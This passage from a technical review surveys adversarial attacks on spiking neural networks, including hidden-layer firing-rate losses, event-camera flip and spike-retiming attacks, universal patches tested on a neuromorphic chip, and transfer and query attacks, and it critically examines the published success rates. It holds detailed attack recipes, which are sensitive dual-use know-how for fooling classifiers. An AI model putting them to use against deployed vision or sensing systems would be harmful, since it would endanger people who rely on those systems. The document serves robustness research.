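Their remedy is to raise the penultimate layer's threshold while crafting the input, then test that input on the original network. Untargeted attacks then succeeded almost every time on all four datasets, as did targeted attacks on the two image datasets. On event data, the success rate of targeted attacks rose at first as the threshold increased, then fell, probably because too few spikes reached the output. Most of these tests did not enforce a strict perturbation budget, so the success rates are not comparable with those at 8/255.

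Raising the threshold probably works because it shifts the surrogate's window, the range of potentials in which a neuron passes gradient. For N-MNIST, the threshold was 0.3 and the window ran from 0.05 to 0.55, so a neuron with a potential of 1.2 passes no gradient. Raising the threshold to 1 moves the window to between 0.75 and 1.25, which includes that neuron. Unlike a surrogate gradient, a higher threshold also changes the forward pass, so the attacker must check that the attack succeeds on the unaltered network.

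### Attacking through a hidden layer's firing rates

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-PTSD*, add a hidden layer's firing rates to the loss. The name comes from an analogy with overactive and underactive brain regions in post-traumatic stress disorder. The method itself doesn't depend on the analogy:

1. Run test inputs through the network and choose a hidden layer that still produces spikes.
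2. For a targeted attack, select the neurons in that layer that fire when the network predicts the target class. For an untargeted attack, select those with above-average firing rates.
3. Run FGSM or PGD with a combined loss. One part is the usual cross-entropy. The other pushes the selected neurons towards firing at every step in a targeted attack, or towards silence in an untargeted one.

The table gives some of the reported success rates for PGD with 15 steps and a budget of 2/255. The last two rows use frames built from event-camera data. The paper calls this temporal encoding but does not test latency encoding.

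| Data, network and encoding | Goal | RGA | HART | PDSG | Spike-PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, direct | Untargeted | 74.5% | 88.5% | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| | Targeted | 0.5% | 41.7% | 0% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Poisson | Untargeted | 18.8% | 30.1% | 13.4% | 56.2% |
| | Targeted | 0% | 9.4% | 0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, VGG, frames | Untargeted | 72.1% | 73.7% | 53.4% | 99.2% |
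| N-MNIST, VGG, frames | Untargeted | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 99.6% |

If these figures hold up, earlier attacks missed a large share of the adversarial examples, especially with Poisson encoding. A plausible reason for the gain is that the gradient from a hidden layer crosses fewer spike functions on its way to the input and can still be useful when the output counts have stopped changing. In one test, targeted attacks succeeded 98.1% of the time with both parts of the loss, but only 7.7% or 15.9% of the time with one part alone. For untargeted attacks, the firing-rate part alone was enough, succeeding 97.4% of the time.

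But some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's formula for success rate. The formula counts all test inputs, including those the network already misclassified, which slightly inflates untargeted success rates. Under the same formula, a targeted attack that leaves every image unchanged should score about 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. The 0% scores for RGA and PDSG mean either that those images were excluded or that the attacks pushed images away from the target class. In the second case, the comparison would be weak evidence about these methods.

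Another problem with the Poisson results is that an attacker who wanted any error should have used the targeted attack instead of the untargeted one. If 90.7% of all test images end up with the target label, at least 80.7% must have a wrong label, compared with only 56.2% for the untargeted attack. Jin and colleagues also report that networks with fewer time steps needed more PGD iterations, but that success still approached 100% in their tests on event data.

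### Does spike timing make a network robust?

Ding and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with all six combinations of three input encodings (direct, Rate-Syn and latency) and two readouts (most-spikes and first-spike). The networks had 500 hidden neurons and ran for ten time steps. The first-spike readout improved robustness with direct encoding and Rate-Syn, while latency encoding was robust with either readout.

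These were black-box tests. The researchers crafted the attacks on a conventional network with a different random starting point, so the attacks weren't tailored to the encoding or the readout. With ten time steps, a brightness change of 0.05 leaves about half of the latency-coded spikes in the same step. A black-box attacker doesn't know which ones, but a white-box attacker could concentrate on the pixels whose spikes will move.

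An earlier experiment in the paper is harder to classify as white-box. In it, a converted network with Rate-Syn kept 96.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. The main text calls the attack white-box because a converted network has a conventional counterpart, but the methods section says the attacks came from a separately trained network. In either case, the gradient came from a conventional network, which has no spike times.

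Ding and colleagues identify only one set of white-box tests in their methods section, and all of those networks used direct encoding. Attacks that used the spiking networks' own approximate gradients were weaker than attacks on the conventional network that used its exact gradient. Ding and colleagues interpret this as resistance to attack, but a poor surrogate gradient would produce the same result. They acknowledge that attacks designed for spiking networks were still immature, and they do not establish how their networks would fare against such attacks.

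The 2018 study by Bagheri and colleagues did use white-box attacks and found latency encoding less robust than rate encoding when the attacker could delete spikes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because an attacker who alters the image can only move a latency-coded spike. Testing whether timing protects a network from white-box image attacks would require a gradient that follows spike times through the encoder and a loss that matches the readout.

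## Attacks on event-camera data and other spike inputs

Attacks on event-camera data usually alter the frames that software builds from the events. N-MNIST recordings have 34 by 34 pixels and two polarities, so ten frames hold 23,120 entries. Recordings in CIFAR10-DVS and in DVS-Gesture, which covers 11 hand and arm gestures, have 128 by 128 pixels, so ten frames hold 327,680 entries.

Attackers can run FGSM or PGD on integer frames if they accept fractional event counts. On binary frames they can only flip entries between 0 and 1, while the gradient measures how a small change would affect the loss. They therefore need a rule that uses the gradient to choose which entries to flip, up to the number the budget allows.

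As in the sparse encoding attack, the gradient's sign narrows the choice to 0s with a positive gradient and 1s with a negative one.

### Choosing flips at random

The 2018 greedy search tested every possible flip, which takes too long on inputs of this size. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* instead samples the flips from the gradient:

1. Compute the gradient for every entry with STBP, and scale the absolute values to lie between 0 and 1.
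2. Select each entry with a probability equal to its scaled gradient.
3. Flip the selected entries whose gradient has a useful sign, and leave the others alone.
4. Run the network on the result. If the label has not changed, repeat, up to 25 times.

An entry with a scaled gradient of 0.02 has a 2% chance of being selected in each round. On N-MNIST, this sampling discarded more than 96% of the entries with a non-zero gradient. The sampling made the perturbations smaller and raised the success rate on most datasets, especially for targeted attacks.

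If every gradient is zero, the attack flips each input entry with a fixed probability and tries again. The paper recommends a probability of 5%, which flips about 1,700 of the 34,680 entries in a 15-step N-MNIST input per random round. A probability of 1% was enough for untargeted attacks, but smaller values needed more random rounds. The attack does not minimize the number of flips.

### SpikeFool

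*Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) introduces SpikeFool, an attack designed to make few edits to the input. It adapts SparseFool, which fools conventional image networks by changing only a few pixels.

SparseFool relies on an older attack, DeepFool, which treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the current input. Suppose the correct class leads by 2.4, and raising three input entries by one unit each would cut the lead by 3, 1 and 0.5. The shortest step to the boundary changes all three entries, by 0.70, 0.23 and 0.12. SparseFool tries to change fewer entries, and here it can change the first by 0.8 and leave the rest. Because the real boundary curves, the attack recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes.

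Büchel and colleagues made three changes for spiking inputs. They round the perturbation to whole numbers at every iteration, restrict each entry to between 0 and 1, and impose a minimum step size η. The minimum is needed because, close to the decision boundary, DeepFool's steps become so small that no neuron's spike count changes, and the gradient vanishes. Without it, the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST inputs.

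The next table gives results for 1,000 inputs per dataset. The parameter λ controls how strongly SpikeFool favours few edits, and 1 is the strongest setting. Büchel and colleagues ran their own version of the random-sampling attack for comparison.

| Data | Attack | Success | Median edits | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool, λ = 2, η = 0.2 | 99.5% | 256 | 24.9 |
| | Random sampling | 100% | 865 | 0.7 |
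| DVS-Gesture | SpikeFool, λ = 1, η = 0.1 | 97.6% | 116 | 2.9 |
| | SpikeFool, λ = 3, η = 0.1 | 100% | 311 | 2.6 |
| | Random sampling | 99.8% | 1,346 | 0.5 |

SpikeFool needed far fewer edits but more time. It mostly added spikes (28 for every one it deleted on N-MNIST), often in small patches. Büchel and colleagues suggest that the network already tolerates isolated stray spikes, so concentrated ones do more damage.

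When an attack has no limit on edits, its success rate is a poor measure of robustness, and the number of edits it needs is more informative. In one test on DVS-Gesture, adversarial training lowered SpikeFool's success rate only from 98.2% to 97.7% but raised the median number of edits from 438 to 1,434.

### Optimising the flips directly

Another approach gives every entry a continuous score and optimises the scores. This requires a smooth substitute for a yes-or-no choice, usually Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to a score, divides the sum by a temperature τ and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Without the noise, a score of 0.5 gives 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature therefore brings the result close to 0 or 1 while still providing a gradient.

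GSAttack, from 2024, uses Gumbel-softmax to alter raw events before software sorts them into frames. According to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, GSAttack is not specifically designed to keep the number of edits small.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025) apply the same technique to binary inputs with time steps of one millisecond:

1. Start with a random score for every entry, and use Gumbel-softmax to turn the scores into flip probabilities.
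2. Flip every entry whose probability is above 0.5. In the backward pass, treat this cut-off as the identity.
3. Run the network and compute a loss with three parts. The first penalises large perturbations, the second penalises spikes from the originally winning neuron, and the third asks for a minimum lead for the new winner.
4. Update the scores by gradient descent and repeat for a fixed number of iterations. Return the input with the lowest loss.

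The attack fooled the network on every input it had classified correctly: 69,369 from N-MNIST, 1,304 from DVS-Gesture and 9,921 from the Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD), a dataset of spoken digits represented as spikes in 700 frequency channels. On average, the attack flipped about 212 entries per input (0.0305%) on N-MNIST, 855 (0.0018%) on DVS-Gesture and 410 (0.0585%) on SHD.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos conclude that their attack beats all earlier gradient-based ones on every measure, but the percentages of changed entries they compare are based on grids of different sizes. With one-millisecond steps, a gesture recording of 1.45 seconds has 47.5 million entries, so 855 flips are a tiny share. Raptis and Stratigopoulos divide SpikeFool's edit counts by 4.75 million entries, but Büchel and colleagues describe gesture inputs of 200 milliseconds in 20 frames, which have only 655,360 entries.

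Flips per unit of time give a fairer comparison. On DVS-Gesture, the newer attack makes about 118 flips per 200 milliseconds, while SpikeFool's median ranges from 116 to 311 across its versions. The newer attack is about as sparse as the sparsest version of SpikeFool, and its success rate is 100%, compared with 97.6% for that version. The attacks were also tested on different networks, so even this small advantage is uncertain.

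### The sparse dynamic attack

The sparse dynamic attack (SDA), which *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* introduced together with PDSG, uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. It then tests the candidates on the real network. Using a margin loss, the attack tries to reduce the correct class's lead over its strongest rival:

1. Compute the gradient of the lead with PDSG. Discard entries that the attack has already flipped and entries whose flip should increase the lead.
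2. Shortlist the k entries with the largest gradients. In the first round k is 10, and it grows by 10 each round.
3. Flip each shortlisted entry on its own, run the network and record how much the lead changes.
4. Apply all the flips that did not increase the lead. If the label is still correct, return to step 1.
5. Once the label has changed, sort the flips by their recorded effect and undo the weakest ones. A binary search finds how many the attacker can undo before the correct label returns.

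Step 3 is useful because a gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, while a flip changes an entry by a full unit. The shortlist keeps the number of tests low. On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack took about 12 rounds on average, and 12 rounds require 780 single-flip tests. The greedy search would need 327,680 tests to choose its first edit.

The growing shortlist also affects the success rate and the number of edits. On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack succeeded only 12% of the time with k fixed at 10. It always succeeded with k fixed at 100, but needed slightly more edits.

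The final set of flips is small but may not be the smallest possible. The attack measures each flip alone, at different stages of the run, but flips can have a different effect when combined. The binary search also assumes that once undoing some flips has restored the correct label, undoing more will not make the label wrong again.

The paper compared SDA with earlier attacks on 100 randomly chosen, correctly classified inputs per dataset. For the success rate with fewer than 800 edits, the table shows each attack's best result among four gradients: the training surrogate, RGA, HART and PDSG. The last two columns come from runs without an edit limit.

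| Data | Attack | Success, fewer than 800 edits | Success, no edit limit | Median edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Random sampling | 34% | 91% | 1,162 |
| | SpikeFool | 93% | 97% | 356 |
| | GSAttack | 0% | 91% | 2,905 |
| | SDA | 99% | 100% | 171 |
| DVS-Gesture | Random sampling | 2% | 100% | 7,587 |
| | SpikeFool | 16% | 69% | 1,908 |
| | GSAttack | 0% | 71% | 8,522 |
| | SDA | 52% | 100% | 770 |
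| CIFAR10-DVS | Random sampling | 4% | 100% | 2,191 |
| | SpikeFool | 70% | 100% | 491 |
| | GSAttack | 0% | 65% | 8,741 |
| | SDA | 82% | 100% | 303 |

SDA fooled the network on 82% of 100 CIFAR10-DVS inputs by changing fewer than 800 of each input's 327,680 entries. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 88%. SDA's advantage over SpikeFool is clearer in the number of entries changed, with a median 38% to 60% lower.

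SpikeFool did far worse on DVS-Gesture than in the tests by Büchel and colleagues, where it nearly always succeeded with a median of 311 edits or fewer. Their network was less accurate (84% compared with 95%), had no leak and was given much shorter clips. The number of edits therefore depends as much on the network and the frames as on the attack.

The gradient ranking accounts for most of SDA's success rate. On CIFAR10-DVS, ranking alone achieved 69% success with fewer than 800 edits and a median of 450. Adding the margin loss, the single-flip tests and the removal step raised success to 78% and cut the median to about 352. Adding PDSG then raised success to 82% and cut the median to 303.

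The number of time steps had a much larger effect. With fewer than 800 edits, SDA succeeded every time at T = 5, 82% of the time at T = 10 and only 13% at T = 20. The median number of edits rose from 87 at T = 5 to 2,570 at T = 20. The input had only four times as many entries, so its size alone can't explain a thirtyfold increase. The 20-step network may be harder to fool, or the surrogate gradient may produce worse shortlists over more steps, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

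A stronger leak also made the attack harder. With fewer than 800 edits, success fell from 99% at β = 1 to 67% at β = 0.25. This fits the neuron model, in which the effect of an added spike fades quickly in a leaky neuron, but the leak also weakens the gradient that SDA uses to find candidates.

### Moving spikes in time

*Time Is All It Takes* (2026) studies an attack that changes the timing of existing spikes without adding or deleting any. Each spike can move only to another time step at the same pixel and with the same polarity, and no two may land on the same step. The number of spikes at each pixel stays the same, so a monitor that counts them would not detect the attack.

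The paper uses three budgets, which limit the largest shift of any single spike, the total of all shifts, and the number of spikes that move. For example, suppose a pixel spikes at steps 2 and 5, and the attacker moves these spikes to steps 3 and 8. The largest shift is 3 steps, the total is 4, and two spikes have moved.

A spike's arrival step is a whole number, so it has no gradient. The attack therefore optimises probabilities:

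1. Give each spike a score for every step it could occupy, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
2. Build a soft input, in which each spike is spread over the steps according to its probabilities.
3. Build a strict input by sorting all possible moves by probability. Accept each move in turn if the spike has not already moved, the new step is free and the budget allows it.
4. Run the network on the strict input, but send the gradient back through the soft one.
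5. Adjust the scores to raise the loss, with penalties for crowding several spikes into one step and for exceeding the budget. Then repeat.

Suppose a spike at step 2 has a 30% chance of moving to step 3. The soft input is then 0.7 at step 2 and 0.3 at step 3. If the loss gradient is 0.1 at step 2 and 0.4 at step 3, shifting more of the spike to step 3 raises the loss, so the attack increases that probability. The network receives the strict input during optimisation, so it is always evaluated on an input that satisfies the constraints. In one test on DVS-Gesture, replacing the strict input with the soft one during optimisation lowered the success rate from 98.5% to 84.3%.

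The next table gives success rates on binary frames for a spiking ResNet-18 with ten time steps.

| Data | Every spike may move one step | Limit on total shift | Limit on spikes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 100% | 97.4% (750 steps) | 100% (300 spikes) |
| DVS-Gesture | 98.9% | 99.6% (8,000 steps) | 98.5% (4,000 spikes) |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100% | 97.0% (8,000 steps) | 80.0% (4,000 spikes) |

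On DVS-Gesture, 4,000 spikes are about 2.5% of the total. Many of the moved spikes were in the background, and the moving hands and arms stayed largely intact.

Integer frames were harder to attack than binary frames. With a total shift of 8,000 steps, the attack's success rate on DVS-Gesture fell from 99.6% with binary frames to 65.4% with integer frames, and on CIFAR10-DVS it fell from 97.0% to 66.0%. The paper's explanation is that a binary network learns to rely on whether a spike is present in a given step, while counts change more gradually over time.

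Finer time steps also helped the defender. On binary DVS-Gesture frames, a VGG network's vulnerability to 4,000 moved spikes fell from 98.9% at T = 10 to 13.3% at T = 40, so some of the attack's success at T = 10 comes from the coarse time steps.

The paper calls the retiming attack competitive with SDA and often stronger. However, the paper counts each moved spike as one edit, even though the move changes two entries, the one the spike leaves and the one it enters. The next table compares retiming with SDA at twice the nominal budget, so that both attacks change the same number of entries.

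| Data and network | Entries changed, at most | Retiming | SDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 400 | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| N-MNIST, VGG | 400 | 18.3% | 72.4% |
| DVS-Gesture, ResNet-18 | 4,000 | 67.9% | 91.2% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGG | 4,000 | 87.2% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet-18 | 4,000 | 42.0% | 100% |

SDA is usually stronger by this measure, as expected, since it can add and delete spikes freely. Retiming still does a lot of damage for an attack that leaves every pixel's spike count unchanged.

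Targeted retiming was much less successful. On integer DVS-Gesture frames with randomly chosen target labels, moving 12,000 spikes succeeded 30.8% of the time, and SDA reached about 34% even with no limit. The paper concludes that targeted attacks on event data are intrinsically difficult. The low success rates of two weak attacks are limited evidence for this, especially since the random-sampling attack reached 86.4% on CIFAR10-DVS in its own targeted tests.

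### Retiming and the role of firing rates

Retiming changes nearly every predicted label without changing the number of input spikes at any pixel, so these counts alone don't determine the network's output. This is compatible with the spike-shuffling test, in which reordering spikes barely changed accuracy. The test shuffles spikes at random, while the attacker searches for the most harmful order.

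Retiming can also change the firing rates inside the network. For example, suppose an LIF neuron with β = 0.5 and threshold 1 receives two input spikes, each with weight 0.6. If they arrive together, the potential reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires. If the second arrives one step later, the potential reaches only 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the neuron does not fire. The input spike count is the same in both cases, but the neuron's firing rate differs, and later layers may respond only to that rate. Researchers would have to measure how the hidden layers' firing rates change under the attack to find out whether those layers also use timing.

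How much timing matters also depends on the task. N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS are recordings of still images, which a network could in principle recognise from event counts alone. DVS-Gesture includes clockwise and anticlockwise versions of the same arm movement, which a network can tell apart only by using the order of events.

### One perturbation for every input

All the attacks above compute a new set of edits for each recording. Universal attacks avoid this by reusing one fixed pattern.

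Büchel and colleagues made universal patches for DVS-Gesture, each designed to produce one target label. They ran PGD on one training recording after another, moved the patch to a random position each time, and continued until the network gave the target label with enough confidence. In simulation, the patches produced the target label on test recordings 77% of the time on average, ranging from 49.7% for a clockwise left-hand movement to 99.0% for a right-hand wave.

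Some of this success came from the patch's position rather than its pattern, because the network relied heavily on location. Patches of random spikes produced "right-hand wave" 80.7% of the time and "left-hand wave" 77.0% of the time, but never produced four of the other labels. When the researchers moved a patch far from the original gesture, the network usually predicted the gesture that normally occurs in the new location.

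Raptis and Stratigopoulos compute a fixed pattern of spikes in a single pass over the dataset. They add up the loss gradients at the first layer for all recordings, turn the totals into probabilities with Gumbel-softmax, and round these to get the pattern. The pattern caused errors on 87.7% of gesture recordings and 78.4% of spoken digits. For a gesture, it contained about 37,500 spikes, compared with 855 flips for their input-specific perturbations.

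They present this as an improvement on the 77% of Büchel and colleagues, but the two attacks had different tasks. Büchel and colleagues' patches had to produce a chosen label on recordings that were not used to make them. The newer pattern has no target label, and its test included the recordings used to compute the gradients. A test on new recordings would show how universal the pattern is.

### Tests on a neuromorphic chip

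Büchel and colleagues also tested their attacks on Speck2b, a prototype chip with 327,000 spiking neurons. They believe this was the first demonstration of adversarial examples on neuromorphic hardware. The chip stores each weight in 8 bits, and its neurons respond to events as they arrive instead of updating in time steps.

The researchers computed the edits in a simulation with two-millisecond steps, converted the added spikes back into timed events and sent them to the chip. They left out the deletions, which were rare. Of 777 attacked gesture recordings, the chip misclassified 88.1%, compared with 93.3% in simulation. The successful attacks increased the number of events by a median of 903, or about 9%. White-box access to a simulation was therefore enough to attack the chip, even though the simulation did not match it exactly.

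The universal patches lost more of their effect on the chip, averaging 68% compared with 77% in simulation. Most of the added events came in a burst at the start of the recording, and the chip could not process them all. The patch for "arm roll" fell from 63.6% to 5.0%, because the chip lost the events that distinguished this gesture from a hand clap. An attacker who knows the chip's limits could spread the events out.

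### In front of the sensor or inside the data stream

SpikeFool and SDA edit the data at individual pixels and time steps, sometimes deleting events. An attacker can make such edits only by changing the data between the sensor and the network. Computing them for each recording also causes a delay, as with any input-specific attack.

Retiming has the same problem. The attack in *Time Is All It Takes* moves spikes by whole time steps, and the paper argues that these changes are realistic because event cameras have timing noise and delays. But event cameras record times to the microsecond, while each step lasts 30 milliseconds if software divides a 300-millisecond N-MNIST recording into ten equal slices. Real jitter could push an event across a nearby boundary between slices, but the attack isn't restricted to events near a boundary. An attacker also can't move an event earlier in a live stream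 without delaying all the others.

A universal patch is the best candidate for a physical attack, because it doesn't depend on the current input and mostly adds events. Büchel and colleagues propose using a light-emitting device in the camera's view, but they did not build one and instead fed their patches to the chip as event data. A light also can't produce every pattern; for example, a long run of positive events requires the light to keep getting brighter. The device would have to be fast and precise, because the patches had a time resolution of half a millisecond and those with coarser timing were much less effective on the chip.

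For sound, Raptis and Stratigopoulos propose converting the universal pattern into audio and playing it near the microphone, but they don't report testing this. Their pattern specifies single spikes in particular frequency channels at particular milliseconds. A real tone would probably trigger neighbouring channels too, and the attacker would have to start the playback at the right moment relative to the speaker's voice.

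## Attacks without the weights: transfer and queries

Researchers measure how much white-box access helps an attacker by running the same attack with and without it. Without the weights, an attacker has to rely on transfer or queries.

### How a transfer attack works

1. Obtain a stand-in network. The attacker can download one, train one on similar data, or train one on the labels that the target gives to the attacker's own images.
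2. Run a white-box attack such as PGD on the stand-in, with a surrogate gradient if the stand-in is spiking.
3. Send the resulting image to the target.

An attack developed on a stand-in network can also work on the target because networks trained for the same task often make similar mistakes. The more the stand-in resembles the target, the more likely the attack is to succeed.

Most "black-box" tests of spiking networks use a substitute model that is very similar to the target. In *MPD-SGR*, the substitute has the same training data, architecture and neuron parameters as the target and lacks only the defence under test. Bu and colleagues say only that their attacker has basic information about the model. Kang and colleagues, who adopted the same assumptions, describe an attacker who knows the architecture but none of the parameters. By NIST's definitions, this is closer to a grey-box attack.

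### What the weights are worth

The table gives Bu and colleagues' success rates on CIFAR-10 with STBP gradients and a budget of 8/255.

| Target | Attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, direct encoding, β = 1 | FGSM | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| | PGD | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| VGG-11, direct encoding, β = 0.5 | FGSM | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| | PGD | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| ResNet-17, direct encoding, β = 0.9 | FGSM | 84.2% | 67.1% |
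| | PGD | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, Poisson encoding, β = 1 | FGSM | 55.0% | 40.9% |
| | PGD | 51.9% | 37.1% |

On the first network, FGSM was 18 percentage points less effective without the weights, and PGD was 13 points less effective. Five steps of PGD without the weights worked as well as one step of FGSM with them.

Bu and colleagues found that a stronger leak made the VGG-11 easier to attack without the weights. Sharmin and colleagues had found the opposite, but they crafted their adversarial images on a conventional network, which has no leak. Bu and colleagues must have used a spiking stand-in, since they attacked it with STBP. A leaky network may therefore resist attacks crafted on a conventional network but not those crafted on a spiking one.

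A budget of 8/255 understates the value of the weights, because white-box PGD already succeeds almost every time. Hao and colleagues also tested smaller budgets and an adversarially trained network. These are their results for PGD on VGG-11:

| Target | Budget | STBP, white-box | STBP, black-box | HART, white-box | HART, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 1 | 2/255 | 65.6% | 21.9% | 65.3% | 24.8% |
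| | 4/255 | 95.3% | 57.3% | 96.4% | 64.1% |
| | 8/255 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Adversarially trained, β = 0.9 | 8/255 | 78.6% | 46.1% | 83.5% | 47.8% |

Access to the weights matters most when the attack is hard. At 2/255, the white-box STBP attack succeeded three times as often as the black-box one. At 8/255, the gap in success rate was 9 points on the undefended network and 32 on the adversarially trained one.

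The choice of gradient can matter more for a transfer attack than for a white-box attack. Using FGSM on a standard VGG-11 (β = 0.9), HART beat RGA by 2.8 points in the white-box attack and by 8.5 points in the transfer attack.

### Transfer between different kinds of network

Xu and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer among 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers: six spiking networks, three convolutional networks and three vision transformers. Two of the spiking networks were trained directly, and the other four were converted from non-spiking networks.

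For each pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They attacked one model with FGSM, PGD, APGD and iterative FGSM with momentum, using a perturbation budget of 0.031 and, for spiking networks, the arctangent surrogate. They then tested the adversarial images on the other model and kept the highest of the four success rates.

The next table summarises the results for all but one convolutional network, BiT-101x3. Where the row and column show the same group, the range covers pairs with different architectures.

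| Crafted on | SEW ResNet (direct) | VGG-16 (direct) | Converted spiking | Convolutional | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW ResNet (direct) | 92.0% (white-box) | 19.3% | 17–21% | 20% | 5–9% |
| VGG-16 (direct) | 15.3% | 89.9% (white-box) | 46–52% | 44–52% | 7–10% |
| Converted spiking | 10–14% | 26–45% | 30–56% | 29–79% | 4–9% |
| Convolutional | 14–15% | 65–67% | 74–99% | 82–83% | 11–20% |
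| Vision transformers | 8–11% | 10–14% | 12–22% | 10–20% | 55–89% |

Attacks transferred poorly between spiking networks and vision transformers in both directions. They transferred best from a convolutional network to a converted spiking network of the same architecture, at rates of 98% or more, because conversion starts from the convolutional network's weights.

Adversarial images made on the two convolutional networks in the table fooled the directly trained VGG-16 about two thirds of the time, more often than images made on any other spiking network did. An attacker therefore doesn't necessarily need a spiking stand-in for a spiking target. Xu and colleagues conclude that attacks don't transfer well between directly trained spiking networks and convolutional networks, which is true of SEW ResNet but not of attacks from the convolutional networks on VGG-16.

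Architecture alone doesn't explain the results either. Images crafted on BiT-101x3 fooled the spiking networks at most 12% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because BiT-101x3 was trained differently, on a much larger set of images and with an unusual image size.

On event data, transfer also depends on the input format. *Time Is All It Takes* crafted retimed gesture recordings on a spiking VGG and tested them on a spiking ResNet-18 and a spiking transformer. With binary frames, the attack transferred well, especially to the ResNet-18. With integer frames, it transferred much less at small budgets. The paper suggests that the event counts in integer frames make the attack fit the VGG more closely.

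### Fooling several models at once

Low transfer suggests a defence: run two different networks on each input and reject the input if they disagree. Xu and colleagues designed MDSE to defeat such pairs. It is a white-box attack on both models, because it needs gradients from each. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each model. For a spiking network, choose the surrogate that raises the loss most.
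2. Multiply each gradient by a set of weighting factors, one for every pixel, and add the results. For a vision transformer, also scale the gradient by how much attention the model pays to each part of the image.
3. Move the image in the direction of the sign of the sum, and clip the change to the budget.
4. Adjust the weighting factors to reduce the correct class's lead.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 pairs, again counting only images that fool both models. SAGA, an earlier attack on several models, gave both gradients a fixed, equal weight here.

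| Pair | Best single-model attack | SAGA | MDSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) and SEW ResNet | 12.5% | 23.9% | 96.8% |
| Convolutional VGG-16 and SEW ResNet | 18.5% | 26.6% | 90.4% |
| SEW ResNet and converted VGG-16 | 15.3% | 18.4% | 73.4% |
| Convolutional VGG-16 and converted VGG-16 | 90.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

MDSE made no difference for the last pair, whose networks have so much in common that an attack on one usually fools the other. For the first three pairs, low transfer gave little protection against an attacker who had both sets of weights.

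Attacks can reach a high success rate without the adaptive factors. On the second pair, an older method that combined hand-set factors with momentum and random image transformations reached 86.6%.

Pairs of adversarially trained networks were more robust. APGD fooled the DM network on 56.0% of CIFAR-10 images and the TIC network on all of them, but it fooled both with the same perturbed image in only 8.1% of cases. MDSE raised this to 25.4%.

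### How a query attack finds a direction

An attacker who can see the target's output scores can estimate a gradient without a stand-in model. The simplest method is to record the score with one pixel raised slightly, then with that pixel lowered by the same amount from its original value. The difference between the scores, divided by the difference between the two pixel values, estimates the gradient with respect to that pixel.

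To estimate a slope by querying a spiking network, the attacker must change the input enough to alter a spike count. In the earlier example with neurons A and B, A fires twice whether its pixel is raised from 0.60 to 0.65 or lowered to 0.55, so the estimated slope is zero. With a change of 0.12 in each direction, A fires twice at 0.72 and once at 0.48, which gives a slope of 1/0.24, or about 4.2. The same test on B also gives about 4.2. Both estimates are close to the true average slope of 4, and neither requires the weights or a surrogate gradient.

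Estimating gradients this way takes many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at two queries per value, one gradient takes 6,144 queries and ten PGD steps take 61,440. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions and averaging the results. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the loss rises, and tries again, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient.

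If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already has a wrong label and move it towards the original, checking at each step that the label stays wrong. Any query attack needs more queries under Poisson encoding, because the attacker has to repeat them to average out the noise.

In *Is Spiking Secure?*, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2020) tested a black-box attack that used a greedy search to alter images without knowledge of the network's internal structure. They compared a spiking deep belief network, an early type of layered network, with a conventional network that had the same number of layers and neurons.

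In *Resiliency of SNN on Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Paudel, Itani and Tragoudas (2021) attacked spiking networks by changing only a few pixels per image. They found that the networks are not inherently robust to many such attacks, and proposed a defence. They ran their tests in simulation and on SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic computer.

Recent evaluations have used query attacks designed for conventional networks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* uses Square Attack with several query limits, alongside white-box attacks that combine surrogates.

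### Using queries to build the stand-in

Queries can also supply the training labels for a stand-in. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) trained conventional stand-ins on the outputs of either a conventional network or a spiking network with random encoding. On natural images, the stand-ins reproduced the labels of both targets equally well.

Adversarial examples crafted on the stand-ins transferred less often to the spiking target in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and method. The average reduction was about 10 percentage points. For targeted attacks, the spiking target was harder to fool in five combinations, about the same in six and easier in one.

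The stand-in was always a conventional network, so it resembled the conventional target more than the spiking one. Part of the difference may come from this mismatch rather than from the random encoding, and attacks made on a spiking stand-in might transfer better. The attacks also used a budget of 64/255, eight times the usual one, so the results provide little evidence about small changes.

### Checking a white-box attack with a black-box one

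If a black-box attack beats a white-box one with the same budget and point of entry, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples, usually because its gradient is faulty.

Hao and colleagues attacked a VGG-11 with β = 0.5. White-box PGD succeeded 42.1% of the time using a gradient based on a conventional copy of the network, while black-box PGD with STBP succeeded 96.0% of the time. The white-box test alone would have made the network seem fairly robust.

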